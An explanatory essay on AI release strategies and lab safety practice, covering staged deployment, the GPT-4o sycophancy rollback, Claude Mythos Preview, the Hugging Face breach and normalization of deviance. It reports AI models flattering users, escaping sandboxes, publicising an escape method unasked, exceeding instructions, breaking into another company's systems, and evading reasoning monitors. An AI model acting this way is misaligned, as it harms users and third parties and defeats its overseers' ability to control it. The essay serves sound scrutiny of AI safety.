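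Delaying AI could harm patients. Hassabis hopes that AI will help cure diseases and provide clean energy, and several of the worried signatories share this hope. If a new diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a month, testing it for another six months would lead to 600 deaths that it could have prevented. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests will uncover a fault that would have killed 1,000 people before doctors noticed, they save an average of only 100 lives, and the delay does more harm than good. If the fault would have killed 20,000, the tests save an average of 2,000 lives, so the delay is justified. These figures are invented, but a real decision needs estimates of both effects. Critics of fast release often leave out the deaths caused by delay, while companies in a hurry tend to leave out the deaths that testing would prevent.

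Nuclear power is a poor example of release and repair, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the records of nuclear power and civil aviation to precautions that engineers built in: layers of safeguards, trained operators and close monitoring of a fairly small number of facilities. Operators also learned from many minor failures, as Wildavsky would have expected, but they could because the safeguards usually kept these from becoming major ones.

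Wildavsky did not recommend trial and error for everything either. He wanted to balance anticipation, which prevents harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from it. Even his plan for relying on resilience would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society that feared the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

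Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the principle than about how many dangers are beyond recovery. He also preferred to spread risks over many different technologies, so that one failure wouldn't bring down everything. If most businesses depend on two or three AI models, a fault in one of them could hit thousands of companies at once. AEI proposes keeping AI open source, so that parts of the system face risks and the whole can adapt. This works when a part can fail by itself, but it doesn't protect against a published model that helps somebody start an epidemic.

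### Which harms can wait for a repair?

Wildavsky's reasoning fits most everyday mistakes and the critics' fits the rare harms that could be enormous and permanent, but many harms fall in between.

| Possible harm | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a bad recipe | Release and repair | The user notices, and little is lost |
| A medical tool reaches patients late | Limited testing, then release with close monitoring | Waiting costs lives too |
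| A hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants | Small trials with outside checks | No single applicant can see the pattern |
| A hospital can no longer work without a faulty system | Gradual adoption, with a backup | Collingridge's dilemma: the fault appears after people depend on the system |
| A published model helps someone make a biological weapon | Prevention before release | Nobody can recall the copies or the dead |
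| People lose control of a highly capable AI | Prevention, possibly before training it | There may be no second try |

A year of testing would be a waste for the first, but even a long run of successful releases would be weak evidence of safety for the last two.

One general model may be able to do several of these things. When a Facebook feature went wrong, engineers could switch it off and leave the rest of the site running. A model has no separate feature for designing poisons to switch off, because it uses much the same chemistry to help a student revise for an exam.

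## Does releasing AI in stages answer the criticism?

Releasing AI in stages is a good answer to the critics when people can notice a harm and undo it, but a poor one when the first serious failure could be permanent. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. The company releases successively stronger systems so that it and society can learn from each. In outline, the developer:

1. tests a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour,
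2. gives it to a small group of people,
3. watches how they use it and what goes wrong,
4. repairs the faults or withdraws the model,
5. lets more people use it, and
6. starts again with a stronger model.

A company can widen access to each model carefully and still be careless about how much stronger the next one is. It might expand access from a hundred testers to the whole public over two months, then replace the model with one that can do far more damage.

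### From GPT-2 to a general strategy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it, for example to write phishing emails. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI's plan, from its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones".

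OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The first version had 124 million. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes what outside researchers found in the meantime. A Cornell University team asked people to rate how credible the models' text was, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had so far seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

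Delaying the release of GPT-2 worked only as long as other people held back too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any stage of the release, because it published the weights.

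OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, presents the caution over GPT-2 as what people do when they expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and iterative deployment as the approach that replaced it. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that nobody's caution had depended on expecting a jump. He argued that GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, since OpenAI released it step by step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Altman's account in April 2026 was closer to Brundage's. He called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

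Brundage worried that if OpenAI remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, it might demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying anything else. He was right to object to that view. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI was much surer of that in November than in February, partly because of what it learned from the smaller versions.

### How does this differ from Facebook's method?

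Facebook also put its weekly releases through tests and a small trial. Iterative deployment differs mainly in the purpose of its tests. Facebook's engineers tested whether a change worked. An AI lab also has to test whether a model works too well at something dangerous, such as designing a virus. A lab's safety framework is its published set of rules for which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Under such a framework, a model could pass every ordinary test and still be unfit for release.

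A lab can also release a model first to security experts it has vetted, whereas Facebook tried its releases on ordinary users. OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users or publish only the tools the models develop.

But in most releases the public still takes part in the test. Altman promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct", which TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* took to mean shipping, learning, improving and repeating. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". That charge is unfair to a trial among experts who know what they are testing, but it fits an unannounced change to a product with hundreds of millions of users much better.

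### The case for small steps

OpenAI's main argument is that AI is improving gradually, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one. This replies directly to people who fear there will be only one try. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes the company's aim of minimizing "one shot to get it right" scenarios by releasing less powerful versions first.

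Gradual release also gives institutions time to prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that people need to experience AI's benefits and faults before they can adapt the economy or write sensible regulations. For example, a school that sees a chatbot write mediocre essays can change its exams before a better one arrives, but it would have no warning if the lab kept every version secret until the essays were brilliant.

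The third argument is that real use exposes failures that tests miss. OpenAI provided a good example in April 2025, though it also reflects poorly on the strategy in some ways.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

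OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

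Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It decided to launch because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

More trials of the same kind would not have helped. People enjoy flattery, so the fault will look like a success in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. Testing on ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

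OpenAI responded quickly. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been fully in use for about three days before the rollback began. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could not take back any angry message or resignation that a user had sent on the model's advice.

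OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the trial results look good. It also planned to invite volunteers to some earlier trials and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update, which it expected to be "fairly subtle". Releasing AI in stages depends on taking small steps, and OpenAI misjudged how large this one was.

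### What can staged release not teach?

Success with weak models may reveal little about strong ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* acknowledged in April 2025 that, for severe risks such as biological weapons, the company had until then considered its models safe to deploy because of "our models' own limitations". Six years of releases had therefore provided hardly any evidence about whether safeguards could contain a model capable of severe harm. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive".

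The steps between releases can also be too large. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes, and he doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be that small. But releases can come too quickly for anyone to learn from them. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 widely available in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At one release every two months, a harm that takes a year to notice would be discovered six releases after the model that caused it.

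A lab can't keep each step small and also give people enough time to study it just by changing its release schedule. Suppose its models improve by 12 units a year. With six releases a year, each step is 2 units and people have two months to study it. With two releases, each step is 6 units and they have six months. To do both, the lab has to slow the progress itself. OpenAI accepts that this may be necessary at some point, and its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organization through which the world could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed".

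Competition makes slowing down harder, and releases may intensify it. A successful product brings in money for the next model and shows rivals what is possible. Six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. Rivals might have made the same progress anyway, so it is hard to know how much any one release speeds them up. If it does, it shortens the time that gradual release is supposed to provide.

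Finally, harm can arise inside the lab before the first public stage. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows how.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed computer environment and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations.

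Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. It changed the training in response to the incidents, nearly all of which involved versions before the final one. Internal use therefore worked as a stage should, by exposing faults that automated tests had missed. But it was also a deployment that put real systems at risk, and the public did not know about it.

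On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release Mythos Preview generally. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

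The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts it with the delay of GPT-2, when OpenAI had only a general fear of what might happen, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. But Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to hold the model back, so the decision was voluntary and the company could decide differently next time.

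Finding flaws proved much easier than fixing them. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had reported 530 to open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The projects had patched 75 of these, or about 14 percent, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

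The security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complains that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos's ability to exploit flaws is the better reason for restricting access, because the difference between models was clearer there. In tests Anthropic ran on part of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working attacks far more reliably than earlier Claude models.

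In the May update, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, it offered access to about 150 more organizations, and its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), still said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote those statements. But an outsider can't tell what changed in that week. The time for repairs was also short. Software developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before whoever found it makes it public. For a flaw reported on the day Anthropic announced the project, that period ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic expected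 many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it could not wait indefinitely for every repair.

Fable 5 had substantial safeguards. Separate AI programs check requests to the model and pass risky ones about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Vetted defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

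Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results, and that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

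Anthropic did not want to withdraw the model, but could do so the same day because the model ran on servers that the company and its partners controlled. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. Anthropic was probably right about the weakness. Still, this is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the number of users had become an argument against withdrawal after only three days.

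### When would staged release be enough?

Staged release would meet the criticism of moving fast under these conditions:

1. People could recover from the worst plausible harm at each stage, including use inside the lab.
2. The tests look for that harm, and the developer decides in advance which results would stop the release.
3. The next stage waits until harms have had time to appear and somebody has repaired them.
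4. The developer can withdraw the model, and its users can manage without it.
5. Somebody with no stake in the launch can examine the evidence and delay the next stage.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the GPT-4o update, but had not tested for the harm it caused. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it feared a specific harm, then moved to general release while most of the known repairs were probably unfinished.

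Outside scrutiny is still patchy. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during talks with American officials before its wide release, but he did not say what they were (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, then dropped the limit a day later after users accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly evaluate safeguards they don't know about. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and open process.

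The first condition is the hardest to meet. If a model could help start an epidemic or escape human control, even a trial with ten people might be too dangerous, and much of the evidence that it was safe would have to come from weaker models.

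## Do the labs in fact move fast and break things?

The frontier labs do move fast, and in 2026 models that several of them were testing got into other organizations' computer systems. But OpenAI also shelved a model that year because it fell short in safety tests. Most of the strictest precautions came after something had gone wrong.

### The race after ChatGPT

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red". Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, partly because it feared damaging its reputation. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella said "A race starts today" and promised that Microsoft would move fast.

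Early users found that the Bing chatbot could turn hostile or clingy in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, then relaxed the limit as it made fixes.

This was almost exactly Facebook's method, and it worked reasonably well. The fault was obvious, Microsoft responded within days, and most of the damage was embarrassment. The more lasting effect was on Google, which had been more careful than most companies. Holding LaMDA back had come to look like a commercial mistake, and in March Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google was responding to race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut precautions because rivals may get ahead.

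### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for dangers the testers already know to look for, but less so for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

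Labs also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't object until the model is already in use, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

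In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, warned of a bigger gap: testing before release does "nothing to catch AI systems misbehaving during training or while being used internally". METR wanted developers to take strong security measures much earlier, as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had its most serious known failure during internal testing.

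### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter and the statement against superintelligence, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index that grades the leading companies. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, though the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats.

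The top-ranked company in the December 2025 edition got only a C+ overall, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The summer review also found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, although outside experts do the grading. A more important limitation is that these experts mostly have to judge what companies have published. They can see that a lab has a plan for containing its models, but not whether somebody has left a gap in the containment. OpenAI's models found such a gap only days after the summer edition came out.

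### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

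These are allegations. ChatGPT has so many users that some will be in crisis whatever OpenAI does, so the states have to show that its answers made things worse. If they do, this will be much stronger evidence against fast release than a late safety report, because people outside the company will have been harmed in ways that an update can't undo.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

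OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team in late May saw an agent using a forbidden communication channel, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI began responding to a related security incident, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the channel or understand its significance. They fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume, and a few days later the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

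OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack.

OpenAI had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had also left out protections that its customers' versions have. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

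OpenAI hadn't released the model mainly responsible, so this wasn't strictly a case of releasing first and repairing later. But it was running a very capable model with weaker safeguards than its public models had, and it closed the gaps after they had harmed another company. OpenAI fairly called the incident a "warning shot", though METR had described this kind of danger long before.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That number is alarming, but it partly reflects how hard OpenAI was looking, since a lab that never reviewed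 its agents' activity would have nothing to report.

### Did caution come before the failure or after it?

OpenAI took the most visible steps to slow down in 2026. Sorting them by what prompted them gives a mixed picture.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Before or after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures its tests had missed | After |
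| August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was a very capable hacker | Both |
| August–September | Delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests | The same signs | Before |
| 20 September–1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | After |
| 28 September | Announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Before any known public harm |
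| September–November | Introduced safety cases and reviews between stages | Mainly the year's incidents | After |

The July suspension is a good example of learning from a small failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a few employees were trying out a model trained to work for long periods on hard problems. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI stopped the trial, then used the failures to write new tests.

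In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its research, and estimated that this increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent.

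OpenAI stressed that these measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is true of the concern about Astra, which hadn't caused any known damage. It's less convincing for the monitoring, because OpenAI had already been using the technology elsewhere but extended it to all such tests only after the one that went wrong.

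OpenAI did put caution first with GPT-6 Astra. It decided on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it was. The company added safety tests and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted users. Less than four weeks passed between the first decision and the release. Axios reported that OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor Astra serious, but the company still released the model first and promised more research, hoping to fix the problem later.

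Many of the new precautions depend on reading a model's reasoning, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to what the model is trying to do (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to discourage models from lying in their reasoning.

The best evidence of restraint is that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of bad test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. In April 2025, by contrast, the company launched the flattering GPT-4o update even though its expert testers felt that something was off.

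The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. But even a month or two can matter a lot when a rival may take the lead in that time. Users never received the version that failed.

The September pause followed a much smaller failure than the July breach. On 20 September, an agent in training managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's new safety measures, describes the response. The monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. (KSL's report, from Reuters, dates the incident to 2 September, but the more detailed account gives the 20th.)

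The new monitoring worked, but the human response was slow. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received a top-priority alert had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September alert may have had a lower priority, but two and a half hours is still a long time for an agent that can work without a break. OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

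OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days over an incident with no reported damage. It treated a near miss as seriously as an accident, which critics of "move fast and break things" have been asking companies to do.

### OpenAI's new rules

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety system that covers a model's whole life in three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model can't move to the next stage until it and its safeguards have passed a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape that isolation.

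In September, OpenAI had also proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" but says that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult, since each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The documents are a promising start, but they can't yet provide the assurance that a safety case provides for an aircraft.

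Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported several ways an agent could evade the monitoring in use in July. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the tests, although the results also show how much its monitoring could miss.

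### How much of the restraint was voluntary?

Some of the labs' caution came at the US government's request. For example, the government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 so that it could assess the model before the public release in July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The companies may also have commercial reasons to talk about danger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked in September what they stood to gain from warning about their own systems. A warning can advertise how powerful a product is, and a reputation for care is useful to a company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was. These motives are a good reason to discount speeches, but a weaker reason to discount a cancelled launch or two weeks without training, which cost money and caused delays.

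Other labs didn't follow OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since Anthropic's models had also got into real organizations' systems, outsiders would need good evidence before accepting this claim. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

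### Normalization of deviance

The leaders who didn't grasp the significance of the May warnings were dealing with a security incident at the time, so they were hardly indifferent to danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume recklessness.

Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice because it has not yet led to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She found that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, rather than knowingly risking lives to save money. If she is right, the sincerity of a lab's leaders offers little protection against the same kind of failure.

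*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters. Somebody usually knew about the hazard beforehand and the organization failed to act, though people tend to regard such disasters as freak accidents. The paper dismisses speculation about AGI wiping out humanity, so one can accept this criticism of the labs without sharing that fear.

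Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms and illustrate them with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Challenger disaster, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger had already slipped several times when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by the night before the launch, the doubters had to prove that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do.

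Barkett and colleagues think the same reversal has happened in AI. For example, Miles Brundage worried that OpenAI would demand "overwhelming evidence" before delaying a release. Another example is a clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, because the people who wanted to launch it had to meet the standard. The new stage reviews should also help, provided that a model stays at its current stage when the evidence is unclear.

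**False assurance from success** means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. If every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights before it would still have been about 38 percent (0.96²⁴), so those flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

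Success with one system can also be poor evidence that a different one is safe. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended a new control system on the 737 MAX by pointing to its good record on a military tanker, although the two versions had important differences. An AI lab makes a similar mistake if it relies on its experience with an older model that couldn't have done much harm to judge a newer one. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence for each more capable model.

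**Structural secrecy** means that information in a large organization stays with the people whose job it concerns and may never reach those who could act on it, even if nobody hides it. Over the years, the operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor.

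The Hugging Face breach fits this mechanism best. One team at OpenAI had seen an important warning in May, and the leaders responding to the incident in July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run.

Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who have left the labs. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that several quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and publicly warned of the risks. Public resignations can mean that warnings inside a company didn't reach managers, or that managers heard them and disagreed.

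**Weakened oversight** occurs when a regulator comes to depend on the company it regulates. Boeing's own employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. The regulator's managers overruled objections from some of its engineers. The plane's new control system could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

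AI labs write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can "approve or reject", and a board committee oversees them. An earlier commentary, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, compared such arrangements to the Challenger launch, where the engineers could advise but had no veto. It proposed requiring four separate groups to all agree before a risky release.

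"Weakened" isn't quite the right word for AI oversight, however, because AI has never had a strong regulator, unlike aviation, whose regulator had decades of authority to lose. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the erosion of oversight may be the most advanced of the four mechanisms. Outside scrutiny of the labs was still limited in 2026, but it was growing, as the government's previews and METR's three weeks inside OpenAI show.

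### What can three disasters show?

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that the cases show how these mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster, which is what an AI lab would most want to know.

Suppose that 60 of 100 organizations doing dangerous work have all four problems, and that 3 of the 60 suffer a disaster. An organization with the problems then has a 5 percent chance of disaster. If only 4 of the 100 had the problems and the same 3 failed, the chance would be 75 percent. Someone who studied only the three disasters would find the same thing in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, one also has to study organizations that didn't fail.

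Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Because the problem seems so common, AI labs are more likely to have it too. But finding it in a lab is also a weaker warning of disaster, since most planes land safely and most nuclear plants never melt down.

A single disaster can also fit more than one theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed the Three Mile Island accident to the reactor's design, which was so complex and tightly connected that some serious accident was bound to happen. Barkett and colleagues regard their explanation as compatible with his, but the two suggest different remedies. If bad habits were the main cause, a better organization could run the same reactor safely, whereas Perrow's theory implies that even a very good one would eventually have an accident.

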